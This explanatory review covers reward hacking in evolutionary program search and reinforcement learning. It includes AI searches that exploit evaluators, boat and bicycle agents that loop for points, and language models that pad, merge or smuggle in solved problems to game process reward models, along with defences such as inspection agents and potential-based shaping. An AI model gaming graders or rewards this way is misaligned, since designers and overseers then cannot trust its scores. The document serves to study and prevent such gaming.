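Dharna and colleagues also describe an automated search for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely. The search ended up exploiting the evaluator that scored the prompts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* lists unreliable answers from cheap language models among the weaknesses that AlphaEvolve exploited. In such cases the test is at fault, because a better-informed judge would score the same candidate differently.

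### Small edits and locked code

Cheng and colleagues recommend limiting how much of a program the language model can change at once. Some systems let it rewrite the whole file, while others accept only small edits that replace one passage with another. In their experience, full rewrites make exploits more frequent and harder to spot. They cite the cases of the deleted memory limit and the missing data, which both came from full rewrites. These two cases make the advice plausible but are too few to measure how much the rate changes.

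Limiting a search to small edits doesn't prevent exploits that need only a small edit. Deleting five characters was enough to defeat the compression test. Cheng and colleagues also argue that a designer can put a memory limit outside the editable part of the file, where small edits can't reach it. They used OpenEvolve, which Poudel and colleagues later found didn't enforce this boundary, though the two groups may have used different versions. Poudel and colleagues propose a patch of about ten lines that would reject edits outside the markers around the editable part, and a sentence in the prompt telling the language model about the markers.

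Replacing the protected parts of a program when it is run is more reliable than trying to stop edits to them. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a search for faster ways to train a small language model. A program could change any part of the code, but the evaluator ran it with the evaluator's own training data, validation data, sequence length and error formula. Redefining the error would therefore not have improved a program's score. The search covered about 900 programs and still found a real improvement, reducing the training time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds at essentially the same error.

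In some problems, the designer can have the evaluator calculate the score itself, without relying on numbers the program reports. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives an example in which AlphaEvolve's program proposes only the centres of some circles, and the evaluator calculates the largest radius they allow, so the program can't misreport it. This works when a proposed solution is easy to check independently of how the program found it.

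### A second agent that inspects candidates

Another remedy is to look for exploits before they spread. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) had a coding agent (a language model that can read files, run code and correct its own mistakes) write each new candidate. A second agent then read the candidate's code and judged whether it solved the problem or exploited the scoring. Candidates flagged as exploits could not become parents.

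The task was to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The best result by a person is 2.634. Each search could use up to 40 million tokens, and the researchers ran each version twice. Some versions let the agent consult a database of earlier attempts.

| Model writing the candidates | Database | Flagged as exploits | Best valid score with inspection | Best valid score without inspection |
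|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Without inspection, the stronger model's searches reported scores above ten billion. These are impossible, as a short calculation shows. The circles fit inside a square of area 1, so $\pi\sum r_i^2 \le 1$. For a given total area, the radii have their largest sum when all the circles are the same size, which gives

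$$\sum r_i \le \sqrt{26/\pi} \approx 2.88$$

To find the best valid score in the uninspected runs, the researchers simply discarded everything above 3.

With inspection, the stronger model's valid scores were equally good in one comparison and slightly worse in the other, and the weaker model's were worse in both. The differences are small and could be due to chance, because there were only two runs of each version. These scores don't support Ishibashi and colleagues' claim that inspection improved the stronger model's results by keeping exploits out of the population. Inspection also uses tokens. In the runs without the database, it reduced the stronger model's candidates from 452 to 338.

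The uninspected searches did surprisingly well given the absurd scores in their populations, possibly because the search chose 30% of its parents from the lower-scoring 80% of candidates, so legitimate programs continued to produce new candidates. Inspection clearly did provide a trustworthy winner, whereas the top program from an uninspected run with the stronger model was an exploit. On this problem, rejecting scores above the known limit of 2.88 would have prevented that with little effort, but many problems have no known limit, and an exploit that scored 2.7 would have passed even here.

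The flagged percentages are among the few measured rates of exploits in program search, though they depend on the second agent's judgement. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The second agent was the weaker model, so it might have missed some of that model's exploits. However, no impossible score appeared in the weaker model's uninspected runs, which suggests it produced few exploits to miss.

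Two models and one problem are a narrow basis for a general rule, and *Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. The project used reinforcement learning to train models to solve machine learning tasks, and exploits were a problem mainly for the smaller models. On difficult tasks, a model would shuffle the sample answer file that came with the task and submit it. The rewards soon levelled off at a very low value. Both observations can be true, because a weak model may settle for an easy exploit that earns a little, while a strong one finds a flaw in the evaluator that earns a lot. If the small reward came from submitting a valid file, the easy exploit is also the closest of these cases to a failure of a stage reward. To counter exploits, the project had another language model check each program before it ran and gave any flagged program a reward of −0.5.

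Researchers can also detect exploits by using tests that the program never sees, or by checking whether it has edited the test files. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, compares these methods with language-model judges and finds that the best choice depends on whether the aim is to limit the damage or to find every case. In AlphaEvolve's interface, a language model reads the experiment's set-up before the search starts and warns about known loopholes. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, this caught common problems, but new exploits still appeared regularly. The mathematicians often ran a short trial, looked at the results, and restarted with a corrected score.

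### Smooth scores and strict checks

Researchers disagree about partial credit, as the two Google Cloud pages do. Cheng and colleagues recommend smooth scores, with some credit even for invalid programs, which may contain good ideas. In one of their searches, a program exceeded the 600-second time limit, but a repaired version took 2.6 seconds and became the best of the run. Poudel and colleagues recommend no partial credit for programs that break a rule about their output, and class them as invalid however good the results look.

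The compression problem shows how a smooth penalty can fail. Suppose a policy may keep 12% of the cache and loses 0.2 points for each percentage point above that. The figures below combine this invented penalty with accuracies that Poudel and colleagues measured. The first three rows use their best policy, and the last uses the full cache.

| Share of the cache kept | Accuracy | Penalty | Score |
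|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 84.6 | 0 | 84.6 |
| 17% | 91.2 | 1.0 | 90.2 |
| 25% | 94.0 | 2.6 | 91.4 |
| 100% | 95.7 | 17.6 | 78.1 |

The penalty stops the policy that keeps everything from winning, but the new winner uses twice the memory allowed. The penalty would have to exceed 1.3 points per percentage point to stop a policy from gaining by keeping even 17%. To set it correctly, a designer would need to know beforehand how accuracy depends on memory, which is part of what the search is meant to find out.

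An ordered score avoids the guesswork here, as it does for programs that fail some of their tests. A policy that keeps 13% of the cache gets credit for being nearly valid but still ranks below every policy within the limit.

A mathematician in the AlphaEvolve study proposed something similar for the problem of slicing every edge of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. The search easily found solutions with a certain number of cuts, but the score then gave it no guidance toward using fewer. The mathematician was wary of the natural remedy, rewarding solutions that slice most of the edges, because "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". The mathematician suggested instead giving a solution with six cuts a score of 5.1 if it came close to needing only five. A member of the AlphaEvolve team proposed measuring this by how the edges are divided among the cuts. A solution in which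 five of the six cuts already slice almost all the edges is better than one in which each cut slices a sixth of them. This guides the search without giving an incomplete solution any credit. The discussion ended with a simpler suggestion, a high penalty for missed edges, which has the same weakness as the memory penalty unless it is high enough to outweigh any saving in cuts.

Sometimes the evaluator can make the check unnecessary. In the compression problem, the evolved program could have supplied only the token scores, and the evaluator could have used its own copy of the code to keep the top 12%. No policy could then have exceeded the limit, and every candidate could have received a smooth score. Evolution can't improve a part of the program that it can't change, but in this case the loss would have been small. When Poudel and colleagues compared different ways of selecting tokens with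 the same scoring formula, accuracy changed by about 0.1 points, while replacing the scoring formula changed it by 67.

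## Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Fixing the evaluator doesn't help if the stage reward encourages the wrong behaviour. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent kept circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It collected rewards on the half or so of each circle that led toward the goal, lost nothing on the rest, and ended up where it had started.

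### What a loop earns

Klassen reduces the problem to a track with four positions in a row, followed by the goal. Each step loses 1 point, except the last, which earns 100, and rewards are not discounted. To help the bicycle learn, the designer adds 3 points for every step toward the goal except the last, which still earns 100.

| | No added reward | 3 extra for a step forward | 3 extra forward, 3 less back |
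|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | +1 | −2 |

Without the bonus, the best ride goes straight to the goal and earns 97 points. With the bonus, that ride earns 106, but one that first goes back and forth ten times earns 116. Going back and forth more times before arriving always earns more.

Discounting limits the total reward from a loop, but it does not reliably make the loop worth less than reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 points at the start, and riding straight to the goal is worth about 103. With a factor of 0.999, the loop is worth about 501 and the goal about 106.

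Subtracting 3 points for each step back solves the problem. A loop then lowers the score by 2 points, as it did before the designer added the extra reward.

### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer chooses a *potential*, a function $\Phi$ that assigns a fixed value to every state. The added reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is the discounted change in that value:

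$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The four positions on the track have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. By the theorem, the task's own reward $R$ and the combined reward $R + F$ have the same best policies, whatever potential the designer chose.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return of an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

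$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the states $s'$ that may come next. Now subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, and both add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets. The subtracted part can go inside the maximum, because it doesn't depend on the next action:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\left(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\right)\right]$$

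Writing $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ for $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ turns this into

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + F(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\right]$$

which is the Bellman equation for the task with the added reward. With bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, that equation has only one solution, so $\hat{Q}$ gives the best achievable returns in the shaped task. Shaping has lowered the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the action that was best before is still the best.

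Klassen notes that the same identity holds for any policy. Shaping therefore preserves the whole ranking of policies from a given start, an exception that the hackability theorem of Skalse, Howe and colleagues allows. But if the task's own reward has a loophole, the shaped reward has the same one.

Without discounting, the added rewards around any loop sum to zero. With discounting, they can sum to more than zero, but the agent still gains nothing by looping endlessly, because every endless path from the same state gets the same total added reward. For example, if a state has a potential of −10 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, an agent that stays there gets $-9.9 + 10 = 0.1$ extra on every step. Over an endless trial, this adds up to 10 points after discounting, the same total as on every other endless path from that state.

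A designer can also put stage rewards for subgoals into this form. Klassen describes one of the paper's test tasks, in which an agent on a grid has to collect four flags in order and then go to the goal. One of the potentials was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

where $n$ is the number of flags collected and $t$ is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. If $t$ is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. Going back to an old flag earns nothing, because $n$ stays the same.

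### Other added rewards

Ng and colleagues also proved, conversely, that any added reward that does not come from a potential may make a worse policy the best one, "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) explain that the original proof applies to a designer who knows nothing about which moves are possible. They extend it to designers who know a little more, for example that the agent moves on a grid and can't jump between distant squares, but not where the walls are. Their main condition is that if a state can lead to two different next states, the agent might be able to choose between them. Rewards from bounded potentials are then still the only additions that are safe in every environment the designer can't rule out.

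A designer who knows the task exactly can add rewards that don't come from a potential and still leave the best policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a known task. On the bicycle track, for example, the designer can give a bonus of half a point for each forward step without a penalty for going back. A loop still loses 1.5 points, so riding straight to the goal is still best.

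The same bonus can do harm on another map. Suppose one route has six steps that count as forward and a shorter one has four steps that don't. With the bonus, the long route loses 3 points and the short one loses 4, so the long route scores better. The converse therefore doesn't rule out every simple bonus, but a designer who uses one has to check it against the particular task, which isn't necessary with a potential.

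### A better starting guess

If shaping doesn't change which policy is best, how does it help? Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, answered this for Q-learning, a common algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every action in every state. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate toward what it has just experienced:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

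The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives the shaping rewards with one that doesn't. The second learner's initial estimates for each state $s$ are all higher by $\Phi(s)$.

If both learners have the same experiences, they make the same corrections. The second learner's higher estimates for the next state add $\gamma\Phi(s')$ to its correction, and its higher estimate for the current state subtracts $\Phi(s)$. Together these equal $F$, which the first learner gets as a reward. The two sets of estimates therefore always differ by $\Phi(s)$. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the estimates for actions in the same state, so with those rules the two learners also behave identically.

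The second position on the track, for example, has a potential of 3. For simplicity, the learning rate is 1 and there is no discounting.

| Estimate at the second position | Shaping rewards, estimates start at 0 | No shaping, estimates start at $\Phi$ | No shaping, estimates start at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either action, before trying it | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Forward, after trying it once | 2 | 5 | −1 |
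| Back, after trying it once | −4 | −1 | −1 |

The first two learners can identify the better direction after trying each one once. The third can't do this until it has found the goal and its estimates for this position reflect the 100 points, which takes several more rides.

The added rewards therefore amount to an initial guess about which states are good, which experience gradually corrects. A bad guess can't change the best policy, but it can make learning very slow. Wiewiora points out that if the starting estimates are too low, the learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. In deterministic environments, estimates that are too high avoid this, because whatever the learner tries turns out worse than estimated, so it tries something else.

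The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent with this potential needs to look only one step ahead, as long as its actions have predictable results. But calculating that potential would require solving the task first, so designers use rough estimates such as the distance to the goal.

### The same rewards in a total score

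The theorem would seem to offer evolutionary search a way to use stage rewards safely. But an evolutionary search usually sees only the total at the end of a trial, and in the total almost all the added rewards cancel. In a trial of $T$ steps they sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate state's potential is added when the agent enters the state and subtracted when it leaves, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain, as Jenner and colleagues also show.

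If all candidates start in the same state and the potential is zero at the end of a trial, the added rewards change every candidate's score by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$. A program that selects parents by comparing scores then picks the same ones as it would without the added rewards, so they do nothing to ease the bootstrap problem.

This conclusion about selection is derived and has not been tested by experiment, but published results come close to stating it. Sapora and colleagues observe that shaping leaves every policy's total return unchanged. In their version, the last step returns the potential to its starting value, so even the constant disappears. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that if only the goal earns a reward and the end potential is zero, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return. In an evolutionary search, all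 unsuccessful candidates would therefore tie.

Adding the same constant to every score does affect selection in programs that pick parents in proportion to their scores. For example, adding 100 to scores of 1 and 2 gives 101 and 102, which are closer in proportion. The constant still can't separate candidates that tied. If each candidate starts from its own random position, $\Phi(s_0)$ varies by chance and makes the scores noisier.

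A potential can guide an evolutionary search only if its end values differ between candidates. Suppose the lamp robot starts 100 cm from a lamp behind a wall, with a potential of minus its distance from the lamp in centimetres and no discounting.

| Robot | Distance from the lamp at the end | Added rewards if the end value is zero | Added rewards if the end value stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't move | 100 cm | 100 | 0 |
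| Stops against the wall | 5 cm | 100 | 95 |
| Has driven partway round the wall | 120 cm | 100 | −20 |
| Reaches the lamp | 0 cm | 100 | 100 |

In the last column, the score is again the number of centimetres gained, and it is higher for the robot stuck against the wall than for the one finding a way round. When a search uses only total scores, both the guidance and the risk come from the end value, so a designer can't keep one without the other.

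The potential still prevents candidates from gaining by repeating a step. Without discounting, the added reward depends only on where the trial ends, so circling, as the bicycle did, or vibrating beside a football earns nothing. But even a large reward for reaching the lamp would not stop the stuck robots from taking over the population before any robot gets there.

Whether the added rewards help depends on how a method uses them, so the difference isn't strictly between evolution and reinforcement learning. Q-learning benefits because it compares actions in each state. A reinforcement learning method that scored episodes only by their total reward would have the same trouble as an evolutionary search.

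Sapora and colleagues combined the two approaches, using evolution to design the potential and reinforcement learning to learn the policy. The evolutionary search looked for potentials that let an agent learn from fewer interactions with its environment. These worked better than potentials taken from the value estimates of an already trained agent. Sapora and colleagues suspect that such estimates are accurate only in the states that a good agent visits, while an agent that has just started learning mostly visits other states.

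### When the trial stops

End values also matter in reinforcement learning. The original guarantee covers tasks that go on forever and tasks that finish in a single final state. But designers often stop a trial after a fixed time, whatever state the agent is in. The end term then depends on the agent's actions, and an agent may earn more shaped reward by finishing in a high-potential state than by doing the task.

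Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proposed setting the potential of every end state to zero. A nonzero value does no harm if every trial ends in the same state and rewards are not discounted. On Klassen's track, the goal has a potential of 9. This adds 9 points to every completed ride, so the straight ride earns 106 instead of 97.

The method in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* does not set the potential to zero at the end of an episode, although the paper shows that omitting this step can change the best policy.

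### Potentials that change during training

To set a fixed potential, someone must know beforehand which states are promising. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets this information from a model that interprets images and text, and keeps improving the potential throughout training. Its guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged relies on a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the potential may change over time, and on the rule that end states have a potential of zero.

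The added rewards cancel only if the potential an agent gains on entering a state equals the potential it gives up on leaving. Suppose an update raises a state's potential from 5 to 7 while the agent is in it. If the program then uses the new potential, the agent gains 5 on entering and loses 7 on leaving, which lowers its return by 2 points. Many programs also store old experiences and learn from them again later, when the potential may be quite different. Bahrpeyma's (2026) review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, finds that theory gives limited guidance on how changing potentials interact with stored experience and with learned value estimates. There is also much less theory on when shaping makes a task easier than on when it leaves the best policy unchanged.

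The guarantee applies only to rewards that a designer adds to the task's original reward. Some systems replace the original reward, for example by having a language model write and revise the code that calculates it. Bahrpeyma treats these systems as a separate class, for which the guarantee has no meaning unless something links the new reward to the original.

### Potentials with a memory

Some useful bonuses depend on the agent's history. For example, a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states must shrink as they become familiar. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that the guarantee still holds if the potential depends on the full state history. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) and its follow-up, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), apply the idea to exploration bonuses. The follow-up allows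 the potential to depend on any set of variables and restores the guarantee in finite episodes by making the end term zero.

A potential that depends on the history of the episode can reproduce any bonus. If there is no discounting and the potential equals the total bonus so far, each step before the last adds exactly that step's bonus to the reward. On the last step, the potential drops to zero, which subtracts the whole total. The bonuses give an evolutionary search nothing to select on, because the final deduction cancels them. An agent that learns step by step can use the early bonuses as guidance, but it also has to learn about the deduction.

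Discounting makes that harder, because a later deduction must be larger to offset the same bonus. At ten actions a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 on the first step of a one-minute trial requires a deduction of about 4 on the last. In a trial that never ends, the deduction is never made, and the potential can grow without limit. The proof then fails, because it requires a bounded potential.

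A potential can also depend on the action, which lets a designer reward a promising move directly. Shaping then lowers each action's learned value by that action's potential. Suppose going forward is worth 10 and has a potential of 5, while going back is worth 8 and has a potential of 0. The learned values are 5 and 8, so the agent would wrongly go back. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent must add each action's potential to its learned value before choosing.

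*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts how Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that a method thought to convert any added reward into a safe potential of this kind can change the best policy. Their replacement gradually reduces the added rewards to zero, so only the task's own reward remains by the end of training. By then, though, the agent may have spent most of its training practising the wrong behaviour.

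## What reinforcement learning experiments show

Experts who replace a bare measure of success with more frequent rewards typically find those rewards by trial and error, as Booth, Knox and colleagues describe. A 2017 robotics project shows what can go wrong in the process.

### The brick that turned over

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each trial lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps. Random movements hardly ever produce a grasp and then a stack, so the researchers added rewards for earlier stages. The agent received these rewards at every step it spent in a rewarded state.

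| Rewards | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 for stacked bricks | No progress |
| Also 0.25 for holding the first brick at least 3 cm above the table | Learned to grasp, very slowly |
| Also 0.125 for having the fingers around the first brick | Learned to grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
| Also smoothly rising rewards for moving the fingers toward the brick, and the held brick toward its place on the other one | Learned to stack |

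Rewarding the grasp did not teach the agents to stack, because they were still too unlikely to get from grasping to stacking by chance. With enough guidance, the trained policy for the full task succeeded in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

The project is best known for a failure in which the arm earned its reward for lifting the brick by turning it upside down. The paper confirms that the agent flipped the brick because the grasping reward used "the wrong reference point on the brick". A point on the underside would explain this, since it rises when the brick turns over. But a Duplo brick is only about 2 cm tall, so a flip would not have raised its underside to the 3 cm in the published reward, and the mistake was probably in an earlier version. Lifting was a sensible step to reward, but the designers had measured it wrongly, and a better reference point would fix that.

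Another failure occurred between two stages, when some agents held on to the brick because they would stop receiving the grasping reward before they received the stacking reward. If the gap lasts four steps, the agent loses 4 × 0.25 = 1 point. A stacked brick then earns 0.75 more per step than a held one, so the agent makes up the loss within two steps. Stacking was therefore the better policy, but an agent that had never stacked a brick had experienced only the loss. Popov and colleagues do not report how often either failure occurred.

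### Targets that came back

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that, like the bicycle, learned to travel in circles, this time in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people would assume the aim is to finish quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

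DeepMind (2020) cites the boat as a case of reward shaping that changed the best policy. This is a fair description, since the targets lie along the route like stage rewards, but OpenAI had not added them. The researchers used the game's own score and assumed that it reflected finishing the race, so the agent was rewarded for the stages but not for finishing. If each target had counted only once per race, as rewards do in Avida, the agent could have scored only three targets in the lagoon and would have had to move along the course to earn more.

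### Larger networks, lower true rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents behave better. They trained agents on a flawed reward, the proxy, while tracking a true reward that the agents never received. They wrote nine proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. The proxies were flawed final measures, not stage rewards. For example, some gave the right concerns the wrong weights, and one measured speed only near a junction.

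The researchers trained neural networks of different sizes. The largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell suddenly when networks above a certain size switched to a different kind of behaviour.

In one traffic task, the network controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The true reward favoured short journeys, while the proxy favoured a high average speed. Small networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic a little. Large networks stopped their cars on the slip road so that nobody on the motorway had to brake.

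An invented example shows why this raises the score. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway, one is waiting to join, and each has 2 km to travel. If the last car joins, all 20 drive at 20 metres per second and take 100 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 25 metres per second and take 80 seconds. The average speed rises from 20 to 23.75 metres per second because the stopped car's speed can't fall below zero. But if that car waits ten minutes and then drives its 2 km in 80 seconds, the average journey time rises from 100 to 110 seconds, and a longer wait would increase it further.

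A larger network can find policies that a smaller one can't, so a reward that works in a small trial may fail in a bigger one. Longer training can have the same effect. In Riverraid, one proxy reward did no harm as networks grew, but it did as training went on. The proxy and true rewards had moved together early in training.

The five cases aren't equally worrying. In the insulin task, large networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a loss because their true reward was the expected cost of treatment, with an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at 32 cents, but many patients would prefer the proxy. The motorway example was the only one tested in which the proxy and the true reward were negatively correlated. Elsewhere the correlation was positive and the true reward could still fall, so a designer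 can't rely on a good correlation in test runs.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. One detector rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one in 89% of pairs on one traffic task, but in only 45% on the epidemic task, which is worse than guessing.

### Scoring an answer or its steps

Designers who train language models to reason also have to choose between rewarding the target and rewarding stages along the way. The model solves a problem by writing out a chain of steps and then an answer. An *outcome reward* depends only on the answer, and is usually 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. A *process reward* is a stage reward that scores the steps. Scoring steps by hand is slow, so a second model, called a *process reward model*, usually does it.

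*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives one formula for this. If $q_t$ is the estimated probability that step $t$ is correct, given the problem and the solution so far, the reward for the step is

$$r_t = \log q_t$$

A step that is certainly correct earns 0, and one that is 90% likely to be correct earns about −0.1. Adding up the rewards penalizes each doubtful step, which favors solutions with fewer of them. Ten steps at 90% score about −1.05, while a solution that puts all its reasoning into one such step scores −0.1. Averaging the rewards removes this incentive but encourages adding trivial steps, which raise the average.

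The way training uses the rewards matters as well. In a method called group relative policy optimization, the model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, often 16. Each solution gets an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one solution out of 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, and each wrong one gets about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, they tie, and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is the bootstrap problem again. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get no correct solution in 85% of its groups.

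### Why DeepSeek rewarded answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason without rewards for individual steps. It earned equal rewards for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Training compared solutions within a group, so the format reward made no difference once every solution in the group had the right format. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

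The starting figure helps explain why this worked. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, only about 7% of groups of 16 attempts contain no correct solution. The model's earlier training on text had largely solved the bootstrap problem before reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek's early experiments with smaller models produced no meaningful improvement on AIME.

DeepSeek also tried process rewards and gave three reasons for abandoning them. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps. Third, using a model as the grader "inevitably" leads to exploitation, so the grader needs retraining, which takes computing power and complicates the whole process.

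"Inevitably" is a strong word, since DeepSeek reports no figures for these experiments and adds that its failed attempts don't prove that such methods can't work. It did find process reward models good at picking the best of several finished solutions. That task is easier because the model writing the solutions isn't learning from the reward model's scores at the same time.

### Padding and merging

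Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, give more detail about how models exploit step rewards. They used a process reward model to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a fairly small language model for mathematics, and compared several formulas. In one of them, a correctly formatted solution with $n$ steps earned

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where $k$ is the number of steps judged correct, and $y$ is 1 if the process reward model accepts the whole solution and 0 if it doesn't. This formula gave the worst results of those compared, because the model learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps. Suppose a rejected solution has four steps, one of them wrong. It earns 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. If the model pads it to 20 steps and leaves the error in place, it earns 0.38.

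On problems the model can't yet solve, padding has as strong an effect on training as success would, even though the formula gives an accepted solution at least 0.6 and a rejected one at most 0.4. This is because the advantage depends on the spread of rewards within the group. If the grader rejects all 16 solutions and one of them is padded, the padded solution's lead of 0.08 becomes an advantage of 3.9. A single accepted solution among 15 rejected ones would get the same advantage if only the verdict counted.

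Another formula had the opposite effect. It divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, so a correct step was worth 0.2 in a five-step solution and 1 in a one-step solution. Without a penalty for doing so, the model began to put entire solutions into a single step.

Rahman and colleagues found a third exploit that did not depend on points for steps. When they didn't enforce a strict format, the model added an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The process reward model graded that problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. The flaw was in the grader, and the researchers fixed it by allowing only one answer and nothing after it.

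*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns of a less visible failure, which format rules can't prevent. If a grader rewards steps that look plausible, the model can learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes two fixes to the training of a model that writes critiques. The process reward measured how well the model's critiques matched those written by people. At first, it counted only the share of the human criticisms that the model covered, so the model wrote far too many criticisms. The researchers then also counted how many of the model's own criticisms matched. Late in training, the model began repeating identical criticisms, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Designers can watch for this pattern when they record the two rewards separately. The researchers responded by telling the grader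 to check for repetition first.

### Judging steps without paying for them

Outcome rewards have a weakness too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a check of the final answer can't distinguish rigorous deduction from a guess backed by made-up reasoning. Training therefore reinforces a bad method each time it gives the right answer, even if that is only one time in four. Even in a sound solution, every step gets the same credit, including any mistake that didn't affect the answer.

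DeepSeek's objection about labels is also weaker now. An earlier project, PRM800K, needed 800,000 human labels to cover 12,000 problems, or about 67 per problem. Rahman and colleagues instead had a language model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. The results agreed with the researchers' own judgements on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Even at 89%, if mistakes are independent, all the labels in a ten-step solution will be right only about 31% of the time.

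The same researchers' main result supports judging the steps of a solution, but not awarding points for them. Their best process reward model wrote an explanation for each step and then accepted or rejected the whole solution, and only this final verdict counted as the reward. The language model averaged 34.5% on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 43.9% after training on checked answers, and 47.4% after training with this reward. The advantage over checked answers is modest, with one more problem solved on each of the 30-problem AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 tests, but it appeared on all six benchmarks.

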